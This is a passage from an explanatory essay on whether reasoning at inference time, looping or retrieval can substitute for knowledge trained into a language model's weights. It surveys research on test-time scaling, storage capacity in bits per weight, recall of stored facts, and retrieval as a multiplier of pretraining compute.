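The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that it doesn't show transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively, and their construction relies on an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. The limits on a single pass apply more directly to trained models, because they hold for any choice of weights.

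Trained models fall well short of the ideal. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested the R1-Distill family, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. For a model of a given size, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems got larger. A small, constant risk of error at each step would produce this pattern. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, and less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000. Larger models in the family solved larger problems, with diminishing returns, but they didn't systematically need fewer tokens. To reason reliably over more steps, a model must either make fewer mistakes or get better at noticing and correcting them, and extra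 tokens alone don't give it either ability.

### A small core with tools

If a model can do so much with a few rules and enough room to write out its steps, many of the weights in today's models may store facts that the models could look up. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed building a "cognitive core" in June 2025. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him as saying that it would have a few billion weights and give up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability. It would run all the time on a personal computer, according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025). At a conference held by the data company Snowflake that June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar ideal of a tiny model with superhuman reasoning, a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool. He thought it rather ridiculous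 to use such models as databases.

Karpathy had explained a year earlier why models are so large. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, he compared pretraining to a closed-book exam in which the student must recite arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words. Models memorise text because it helps with this task. But the same text also contains the demonstrations of thinking that a small core would need. For example, a worked chemistry problem teaches a method but also mentions acetone and its boiling point.

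So he expects models to get larger before they get smaller. Large models would help rewrite the training data in a cleaner form, the next models would learn from that data and improve it again, and eventually a small model could learn from the result. The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* reports his view that even a model with 1.5 billion weights, the size of GPT-2, could then seem smart, although it might do worse on some benchmarks of factual knowledge.

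Developers have already taken steps in this direction. OpenAI released a smaller model, o1-mini, alongside o1-preview, and one of Sequoia Capital's interviewers said its appeal was that it kept the reasoning but removed some of the world knowledge. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that researchers train small models on high-quality data generated by large ones, a technique called knowledge distillation. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told the magazine that a model with 8 billion weights is "actually pretty good" at many tasks.

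Removing the facts from a model might damage its reasoning. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, suggests that a technique may depend on the stored examples, so a model that lost them would lose the technique too. A chemistry student may understand equilibrium only through the dozens of reactions she has worked through, and if she forgot them all, she might lose the concept. Goedecke also cites interpretability research by Anthropic, which found that larger models have better abstractions. When asked about dogs, a small model activated only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs abstractions like these, and they don't fit in a few billion weights, a strong core that small may be impossible.

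A successful core would still be a serious problem for Pachocki's view, because it would be very capable despite having a high pretraining loss. It would predict ordinary text badly, since it wouldn't know the names, dates and quotations in it. But a successful core would be weaker evidence against the claim that training cannot be replaced. On Karpathy's plan, the core learns from data that much larger models have prepared, so the large training runs still take place, but earlier and in a different model. The facts are stored in documents instead of the core's weights, and the core has to find and use them as well as a model that had stored them.

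### Thinking for longer than in training

The reasoning view also depends on how long a model can keep reasoning usefully. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, considers a model whose longest chain of thought during RL was 100,000 tokens. It might improve with more tokens only up to 100,000, in which case its developer would have to train it on longer tasks before more reasoning would help. Or it might keep improving at a million tokens or a billion, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. If models have a lot of it, a company can train a model once and then use more compute at inference to get far more ability than the model showed in training.

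More exactly, he defines $N$ as the amount of computation per task such that 99% of all the training computation went on tasks using $N$ or less. He doesn't use the single longest task because a model is unlikely to learn much from one outlier. Suppose a run has ten million tasks of $10^{17}$ operations each and one task of $10^{21}$. The outlier accounts for about 0.1% of the total, so $N$ stays at $10^{17}$. A method shows compute extrapolation if performance continues to rise when the model uses more than $N$ on a task.

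Tillman describes the amount of extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising, so a model that improves up to $20N$ has a ceiling of 20. He believes that in many cases there may be no absolute ceiling, or one somewhere between a thousand and a million. The slope compares the gains beyond $N$ with what the earlier trend would predict. If $f$ is a curve fitted to the model's scores below $N$, and $S(C)$ is its actual score with a larger amount of computation $C$, the slope is

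$$p = \frac{S(C) - f(N)}{f(C) - f(N)}$$

Say a model scores 50 at $N$, and the curve predicts 70 at $100N$. If it scores 60, it has made half the predicted gain, so $p$ is 0.5. A slope of 1 means the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 means extra thinking no longer helps.

Tillman thinks there is pretty good evidence that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had little or no compute extrapolation. He thinks AI companies began to master it only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some domains. Tests of early reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty are consistent with his view. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025) reported that accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain complexity. As the puzzles approached that point, the models began to write less, even though they had tokens to spare. This suggests that they had not learned to use a larger budget,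 but the evidence is indirect, because a model that stops early hasn't shown what it would do if it continued.

Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, according to *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested models with very different numbers of tokens. Around 8% of the tasks in a set of short cybersecurity challenges were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

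These are large gains, but outsiders can't tell whether 50 million tokens is beyond $N$ for any of these models, because they don't know how much computation the developers used per task in training. Some of the increase may also have little to do with better thinking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same work from using more compute because there is more work to do. A programmer who takes a week to write a large program hasn't necessarily thought harder than one who takes an hour to write a small one. AISI found that the number of tokens needed rises with the time a skilled human would take, so a small token budget may stop a capable model before it has finished.

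The gains also depend on the kind of task. Tillman expects reasoning to improve performance further on tasks where a model can easily recognise gradual progress, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, AISI found that every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The poker program could also check its results, by counting the chips.

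### What the reasoning view has to show

To make the strong case for reasoning, its supporters would have to show that a weaker base model, with enough RL and thinking, can match a better one across a wide range of work, including tasks that give the model no feedback on its progress. The cost would also have to be acceptable, which depends on how much training a given amount of thinking can replace. Time is another limit. Brown points out that if a model thinks for three weeks, its developers need at least three weeks to find out how well it did, and the steps of a single chain of thought can't run in parallel.

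Refuting the weak form would be harder, because the kinds of reasoning that have worked best all came from training. Tillman lists long chains of thought, repeated passes through the same layers and teams of cooperating agents as methods that models learn. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by RL without worked examples first, and its answers grew longer and more accurate as training went on. Majority voting needs no such training, but it levels off before 100 samples. Even a model with a very high ceiling would only be reasoning for longer in a way it had already learned in training.

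## Can a model reason its way to facts it never stored?

A closed model has no documents, search engine or other tools, so its output depends only on its weights, the question and chance. If the weights contain nothing about a fact and the question gives no clue to it, longer thinking cannot supply it. But this limit applies to fewer questions than it first appears to, and models often fail to produce facts that their weights do contain.

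### From a fact to an answer

Suppose Maria's birthday is 9 March, and no text that a developer could collect mentions it. For a model to answer "When is Maria's birthday?", the date would have to get from the world into the training data, from the data into the weights, and from the weights into the answer. With $A$ for the true date, $D$ for the data, $W$ for the weights and $R$ for the model's reply, the chain is

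$$A \rightarrow D \rightarrow W \rightarrow R$$

Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The training program has the data but no access to Maria, and the finished model has the weights but no access to the data. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(A;R) \le I(A;W) \le I(A;D)$$

where $I(A;R)$, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which seeing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$. A birthday that could equally well be any of 365 days has $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits, of uncertainty. If the data contain none of those bits, the weights and the reply can't contain any either.

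Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, applied the theorem to reasoning with fixed weights. They place a transcript between the weights and the reply, containing every prompt the method sends the model and everything the model writes back. This covers long chains of thought and votes among many samples. A longer transcript still comes from the same weights, so it can't raise the limit. Their proof concerns what they call arbitrary facts, such as a particular person's birthday, for which every candidate answer is equally likely and the answers to other questions don't help.

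A model with no information about Maria's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, however long it thinks. Sampling fifty answers raises the chance that at least one is right to about 13%, but nothing in the weights distinguishes the right one, so the model's final choice still has a 1 in 365 chance. If the training data had mentioned that Maria is a Pisces, the model could work out that her birthday falls between about 19 February and 20 March. Its chance would then rise to about 1 in 30, and more thinking would not improve it.

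Zhao and colleagues also use Fano's inequality to turn bits into a limit on accuracy. For $m$ equally likely answers,

$$\Pr[R \ne A] \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;W) + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

In Maria's case, where the weights hold no information, the inequality only shows that accuracy can't exceed about 12%, a much weaker bound than the direct calculation gives. The inequality is more useful when a model has partial information about a question with very many possible answers.

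### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can produce the value of $2^{100}$, a number with 31 digits, without having seen it, because it can multiply. The data processing inequality doesn't prevent this. Arithmetic leaves no uncertainty about the value, so training doesn't have to add any information about it to the weights. The same is true of theorems. The axioms determine everything that follows from them, and the only obstacle is the work of finding it.

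The groundbreaking mathematics that Pachocki credits to OpenAI's recent models is therefore consistent with the argument about birthdays. The models could not have recalled a new proof from their training text, but they could have learned the definitions, techniques and earlier theorems that it builds on, and then derived the proof from them at inference time.

Some scientific facts, like trivia, are better remembered than derived. Acetone's boiling point follows in principle from quantum mechanics and the structure of the molecule, so a student who knew those laws could approximate it with enough time, but remembering the number takes far less work. A person's birthday can't be derived this way and has to be learned by observation.

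Many questions need both kinds of knowledge. FRAMES, one of the question sets that Zhao and colleagues used, includes a question about which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. To answer it, a model needs to have stored the year of his death and the albums' release dates, but it doesn't need to have seen them together.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Classical information theory assigns zero bits to $2^{100}$ because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Kolmogorov complexity also assigns it very little information, because a very short program can print the number, as with the digits of pi. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) argues that both measures miss much of what models learn. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games only by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm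 are short, so by both measures AlphaZero's weights contain almost no information, even though they are large and enable it to play at a superhuman level.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that depends on how much computation the observer can afford. Among all the programs $P$ that run within a time limit, take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data $X$ using its predictions. For the best program, $|P|$ is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that such an observer can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random.

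A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but an observer who lacks its secret starting value can't predict the output in any reasonable time. The output therefore has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. In Conway's Game of Life, by contrast, a few simple rules update a grid of cells, and recognisable shapes emerge that travel across it. An observer with unlimited time could simulate every cell from the rules. An observer with less time would do better to learn the shapes and how they behave. That takes a longer program than the rules do, so in this sense running the rules creates something new to learn.

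A rough way to measure epiplexity is to take the area under a model's loss curve above its final loss. Suppose the loss averages 3 bits per token over the first million tokens of training and 2.5 over the next million, then settles at 2. The area is 1 million bits plus 0.5 million, or 1.5 million. If a sender and receiver transmitted the text by training identical copies of the model on it, they would need 1.5 million more bits than if the copies had known the text's patterns from the start.

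Epiplexity makes precise the idea that computation can create knowledge, but it doesn't show that inference can replace training. AlphaZero did its computation during training and kept the results in its weights, whereas a chain of thought leaves the weights unchanged. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure a model learns will help with a particular task. Computation also can't recover Maria's birthday from data that don't depend on it.

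### How many bits fit in a weight

Observed facts take up space in a model's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or weight. They trained models on artificial facts whose information content they could calculate, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues later used the same method in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). A program invents people, picks a gender, birth date, university, degree subject and employer for each at random, and writes short biographies from these details. After training, the probability that the model gives each correct detail shows how much it has stored. If it gives the correct birthday out of 365 a probability of 1/365, it has stored nothing about that birthday. If the probability is one half, only 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored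 7.5 of the 8.5 bits needed to specify the birthday.

At two bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The rate held when they reduced each weight's precision to 8 bits. At that rate, storing the birthdays of eight billion people would take about 34 billion weights, not counting their names.

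Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, using random data. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. There were no patterns to learn, so a model could lower its loss only by memorising. The team trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total amount memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

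The two experiments used different tasks. A model trained on biographies has to connect a name with the right details and also learn how the sentences work, while Morris and colleagues counted every bit saved on raw strings. They also trained their models for much longer. A million steps with 2,048 sequences each would repeat each sequence in a set of 36,000 more than 50,000 times, while Zhu and colleagues repeated each biography 1,000 times. These differences probably explain much of the gap, although no one has varied them one at a time in an experiment.

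*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the random-data test to random labels and found a much lower capacity, about 0.8 bits per weight. All these figures measure what a particular training run stored, so they are lower bounds on what the weights could hold.

Even at the higher figure, a model can store far less than its training text contains. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that, so training has to discard most of the detail. When the researchers trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full and then relied increasingly on general patterns. A model is therefore unlikely to retain a fact that appears only once in 15 trillion tokens.

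### More computation without more weights

A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times before making a prediction. This adds computation but no weights, and the model produces no text between passes. Zhu and colleagues, who developed a family of looped models called Ouro, used smaller versions to test whether the extra computation helps a model store facts or use them. They trained models with 1 million to 40 million weights on the biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people. The models stored about 2 bits per weight whether they used one pass or four.

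Looping made models much better at combining what they had learned. In one task, models had to find the remainder when the result of an arithmetic expression is divided by 23, without writing any steps. Each operator came before its numbers, so "+ × 5 7 4" meant 5 × 7 + 4, which is 39 and leaves a remainder of 16. On expressions with 24 operations, a two-layer model got 7.5% right, while one that ran its two layers six times got 78%. An ordinary twelve-layer model, which does the same amount of computation as the looped model with far more weights, got 34.8%. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain three facts together, such as who taught the teacher of someone's instructor.

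These models also looped during training, so the experiment compares two ways of training with the same number of weights. It doesn't test adding computation to a finished model. Zhu and colleagues tested that separately with the full-sized Ouro models, which they had trained with up to four loops. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the smaller model scored 67.5% with four loops but 64.5% with eight. At least on this exam, it showed none of the compute extrapolation that Tillman describes.

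### Longer thinking on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without search. One set, SimpleQA, consists of short questions with a single answer, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Thinking for longer usually made little difference to accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. Taking a majority vote among 15 answers didn't help o3-mini either.

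Some models gave more wrong answers when they thought for longer. Most of the models tested were told to reply "I don't know" unless they were sure. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by about 25 percentage points. About 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one chain of thought, it tentatively guessed that an event happened in 2005, invented supporting details, and became "fairly sure" of the wrong year.

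Turning thinking on had a much larger effect than extending it. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% with minimal thinking to 41.4% with an average of about 480 reasoning tokens. It attempted more questions and got a larger share of its attempts right, about 74% compared with 45%. On FRAMES, where many questions require combining several facts, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, though without thinking it had declined to answer three quarters of the questions. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 3.8% on SimpleQA without thinking and 3.3% with it.

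Both results are consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits a model to what its weights hold, not to what it can produce immediately. GPT-5's weights apparently held many answers that the model could produce only after some reasoning, while Qwen3-8B's weights probably held few such answers.

### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to where the fact appears and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question, without thinking first. To test whether it could recall the fact, they removed the article and asked four questions. Two asked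 where Oasis played its first gig, and two asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

By this test, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With thinking, they failed to recall only 11–12%. Across the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. The models may have guessed some of these apparently unstored facts or inferred them from other facts, and the test may have missed others that were in the weights.

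Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited articles and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking helped more with rare facts than with popular ones.

The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it is. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. The surrounding article may also have helped the model guess, although the team tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, so a model that has stored nearly all of these facts may still lack many others.

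*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated how reasoning helps with questions that have no steps to work through, by comparing models with reasoning switched on and off while the weights stayed the same. Reasoning raised pass@k throughout, and the advantage often grew as the number of samples approached 100. Luck could account for some of this, since a hundred guesses at a year may include the right one. But Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning also made models answer the same question correctly more consistently, which more varied guessing would not do.

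Part of the benefit came from computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. The model's accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A single copy of the phrase helped less. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, which may bring out an answer that one pass would miss. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens on these questions and then declined, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

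The rest came from recalling related facts. When the researchers asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model got it wrong without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got it right. The researchers then removed the statement that gave away the answer and gave the model the other facts from the list with reasoning switched off. It was right again. The list came from the model's own weights, so it added no information that the weights lacked, but it made the stored answer easier to find.

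This kind of recall can also fail, because the model may invent the related facts. On the same version of SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared answers to the same question. Using only the chains of thought with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, the researchers had to check the facts with a search engine to identify those chains, so this improvement depends on information from outside the model.

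Models also have to learn how to retrieve facts from their own weights. Ma and Hewitt, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), found that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall but not their mathematics. For gpt-oss-20b, recall on a set of trivia questions rose by 1.1 percentage points. The models had evidently not learned to reason about facts as well as they could, and RL made them better at it. That fits the weak form of the claim, since the gain from RL again came from changing the weights.

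### Small models and obscure facts

Small models have been catching up quickly on reasoning tests. One estimate, the Densing Law, is that the ability developers can fit into a given number of weights doubles about every three and a half months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) examined whether the same is true of obscure facts, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on subjects such as the founding years of little-known museums and the work of rarely cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weights.

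Li then estimated how much newer models had improved over older ones of the same size. The table includes his own test and four others.

| Test | What it mainly requires | Gain per month at the same size, in percentage points | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science reasoning | 1.99 | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 0.82 | 25 |
| MMLU | knowledge and reasoning | 0.58 | 30 |
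| Li's test | obscure facts | 0.09 | 93 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 0.03 | 10 |

In a slightly larger comparison of 100 models, the gain on Li's test was 0.13 points a month, which he could not distinguish from zero. The Densing Law predicts 1.29. Developers have apparently learned to fit much more reasoning into a small model, but hardly any more facts.

Li's choice of questions makes the link with model size look stronger than it is. He used six models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped about 15% of them because a larger model had failed where a smaller one succeeded. SimpleQA wasn't filtered this way and shows the same flat trend, but that result comes from only ten models.

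Other tests also found that size matters most for rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models' accuracy in recalling scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the model's size and how often the topic appears in the training data. Larger models mainly extended their recall to less-cited work. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) measured how often models completely recalled obscure facts on which accounts differ. Open models with fewer than 10 billion weights did so 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% for the best model with more than a trillion. Reasoning substantially helped some of the strongest models, but it sometimes led a model to treat one account as the consensus and leave out the other.

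Thinking added an average of only 2.3 points on Li's test, across 30 pairs of models with and without it. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, and some of the losses probably came from models declining to answer more often. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is much better at reasoning than GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning stage, but it did no better on the test's obscure facts, scoring 76.9% to GPT-4.1's 77.2%.

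Thinking helped most with facts at the middle levels of obscurity and did not help with the most obscure. This pattern helps reconcile Li's results with those of Calderon and colleagues. Models can recall very common facts without thinking, and the rarest are probably not in the weights at all. Training has stored the facts in between, but not firmly enough for immediate recall. A small core like the one Karpathy proposes would have few such facts to recover, however well it reasoned.

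## Knowledge supplied in the context compared with knowledge trained into the weights

The data processing inequality implies that a model without access to outside information cannot produce facts that its weights lack. Retrieval avoids this limit by putting the facts in the context. If models can look up whatever they are missing, developers could do much less training, but what they would lose is less obvious.

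### Why lookup needs fewer weights

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares models that memorise facts with models that query a database. In the test data, each person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 current addresses and 100 occupations, which allows about 2.5 billion different descriptions of a person.

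A model that memorises these facts needs a different setting of its weights for every possible set of answers. With $P$ weights of $b$ bits each, it has at most $2^{bP}$ settings. For $N$ people, there are 2.5 billion to the power of $N$ possible sets of answers, so

$$P \ge \frac{N}{b}\sum_{a} \log_2 m_a$$

where $m_a$ is the number of possible values for attribute $a$. The sum here is about 31.2 bits per person. At the 2 bits per weight that language models tend to store in practice, a million people would take about 15.6 million weights, and two million people would take twice as many.

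A model with a database only has to identify which attribute the question is about, write a query containing the person's name, and copy the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer with at most eight layers can do this. The number of weights it needs depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people.

They then trained small transformers, with 2,000 to 600,000 weights, to see whether real models behave this way. The memorising models needed about eight more weights for each extra fact. The models with a database also needed more weights at first, but hardly any more after about 1,000 facts. Database models trained on fewer facts than that memorised their database and did badly with new ones, while those trained on more learned to write queries and could use databases they had never seen.

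Memorising new facts can also damage a model's existing abilities. When the team trained existing models on up to 50,000 of these facts, the models got worse at choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage, a rough test of general language ability. The smallest models declined most. Learning to query the database took fewer than 20 training steps and left this ability almost intact, although each answer then took more computation because the model had to write a query first.

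The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary and that the database always returns the right value for a correctly written query. When the team made family members more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer weights to memorise the same number of facts. Lookup therefore saves the most weights on facts that follow no pattern, like Maria's birthday.

### Looking things up in the training data

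In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) at Apple and Stanford tested whether a model benefits from searching its own training data. They pretrained five models on web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and mathematical text, then let the models retrieve documents from the same collections while answering questions. One small model found the 100 most relevant documents in each collection, and another ranked the best of these.

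To express the gain from retrieval as pretraining compute, they fitted a curve of score against compute for models without retrieval, then read off the compute needed to match each score with retrieval. The smallest model, for example, scored 48.7% on the MMLU exam after $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations of pretraining. Retrieval raised this to 60.6%, which the curve reaches at about $3.0 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 5.3 times as many.

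| Weights | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Equivalent increase in pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

The average is 4.9 times. The multiplier first rises, perhaps because a model must be fairly good to use the documents, and then falls as models store more of the material themselves. The last figure is the least certain because the curve is extrapolated there. Matching that score would take about three times more compute than any of the five models used.

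The smaller models had seen only part of the collections in training, so retrieval might have helped by giving them new text. Fang and colleagues checked this by searching only as much text as each model had trained on, and the gains on MMLU were similar. They also removed documents that shared long passages with the test questions, which made little difference on MMLU. The models had evidently missed a lot of useful information in text they had already processed.

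Retrieval also helped on questions that do not depend on recall. It improved results as much as a 6.2-fold increase in compute on science and mathematics subjects, but only as much as a 2.5-fold increase on the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge may be harder to absorb in pretraining. They also suggest that the retrieved text may let the model do more computation, as the repeated "Let me think" did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

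Retrieval greatly improved accuracy on obscure facts. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, correctly answered 1.5% of SimpleQA questions without retrieval and 74.0% with it. GPT-5 scored 41.4% from memory in tests by Zhao and colleagues, though under different instructions. On MMLU, retrieval raised the Llama model's score from 71.6% to 77.7%, and adding a majority vote over several answers raised it to 81.0%. Fang and colleagues estimate that retrieval alone was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 3.6, voting alone by 2.1, and the two together by 8.1. The gains roughly multiply, so retrieval and extra computation seem to make up for different weaknesses.

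These results strongly support giving models a search tool. They are weaker evidence that lookup can replace pretraining, because every model in the experiment was pretrained, and the larger ones still did better with retrieval than the smaller ones did. The 6.4-billion-parameter model with retrieval only matched the 12.6-billion-parameter model without it. A multiplier of five is valuable, but it only reduces the training needed, and it shrinks as models grow.

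### What a model must already know

A search helps only if someone thinks to make it. A person who doesn't know that bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas has no reason to look it up before mixing them. A model with little stored knowledge would have the same trouble with any question that doesn't mention the important fact.

It would also have trouble judging what it found. Morris (2025), in *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*, a talk by one of the researchers behind the estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, gives the example of a company whose documents are half about Visa and half about Mastercard. Most retrieval systems turn each document into a list of numbers and return those closest to the query. A general-purpose system puts the two companies close together, since both issue credit cards, so a question about Visa may bring back a document about Mastercard. A model that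 knows the business can discard it, and one that doesn't may answer from the wrong contract. (Morris describes ways to improve the search itself by taking the rest of the collection into account.)

The choice of document store also affects accuracy. Fang and colleagues compared two copies of Wikipedia from June 2025. The Llama model scored 59.1% on SimpleQA with a widely used copy and 69.0% with one they had extracted themselves, which preserved more of the tables and information boxes.

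Other knowledge isn't written in any document. Suppose that 6% of patients with a certain mild combination of symptoms are seriously ill, compared with 4% of similar patients. A doctor who has seen thousands of cases may worry slightly more about the first group. But the pattern doesn't appear in any single case record, and retrieving ten records would not reveal it, because most sets of ten would contain no serious case or just one. Pretraining is good at picking up such tendencies, because learning each one slightly lowers the loss on many tokens. It picks up much of grammar, style and programming practice in the same way, and a model needs these continuously and could not look them up before every word.

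A model has to learn even how to use the text in its context. A later part of *Physics of Language Models*, from November 2026, gave base models seven short sentences. Three stated people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asked for one of those other people's birth years. The answer takes two steps, and everything needed is in the context. No model reliably beat the one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, including models with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of pretraining. Finished commercial models have no trouble with questions like this, so further training can teach the skill, but a model with too little training can't benefit much from knowledge supplied in its context.

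Fang and colleagues found that adding retrieval changed fewer of a model's answers (28.1%) than doubling its size did (39.7%). They concluded that when retrieval failed to help, the model had more likely ignored the documents than been misled by them.

### Comparisons that a small trained model could solve

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment in favour of training knowledge into the weights. The researchers trained a small transformer on invented facts and asked it to draw conclusions without writing any steps.

 

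The task was to compare people on attributes such as age. Suppose the facts are that Bob is 40, Carl is 35, Ann is older than Bob, and Dan is younger than Carl. Ann must be older than Dan, even though neither of their ages is given. Finding such a chain took a lot of searching, because each person in a question appeared in more than 50 facts on average and each person who could link them appeared in more than 900.

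Wang and colleagues put the same facts in the contexts of two leading models of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro received either all the facts (about 28,200 for each attribute) or about 5,400 selected by a retrieval step. GPT-4-Turbo received only the smaller set, because the full set didn't fit in its context. The possible answers were younger, older or the same age, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

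| Model | Where the facts were | Correct without written steps | Correct with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | context, selected facts | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | context, selected facts | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | context, all facts | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Small transformer | weights | 99.3% | not tested |

Gemini's scores with written steps are below chance because, when it had all the facts, it answered about 71% of the time that the question could not be decided. Wang and colleagues counted these answers as wrong.

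The small model succeeded because it had done the searching during training. Wang and colleagues looked inside it and found that it had worked out most of the missing values, although its training didn't require it to. If Ann is older than everyone aged 39 and younger than everyone aged 41, she must be 40. Storing her age takes much less space than storing every comparison that involves her, and it predicts them all. With the ages stored, the model could answer a question about Ann and Dan just by looking up two numbers and comparing them. This is a clear case of compression producing an ability, as Sutskever's argument would predict.

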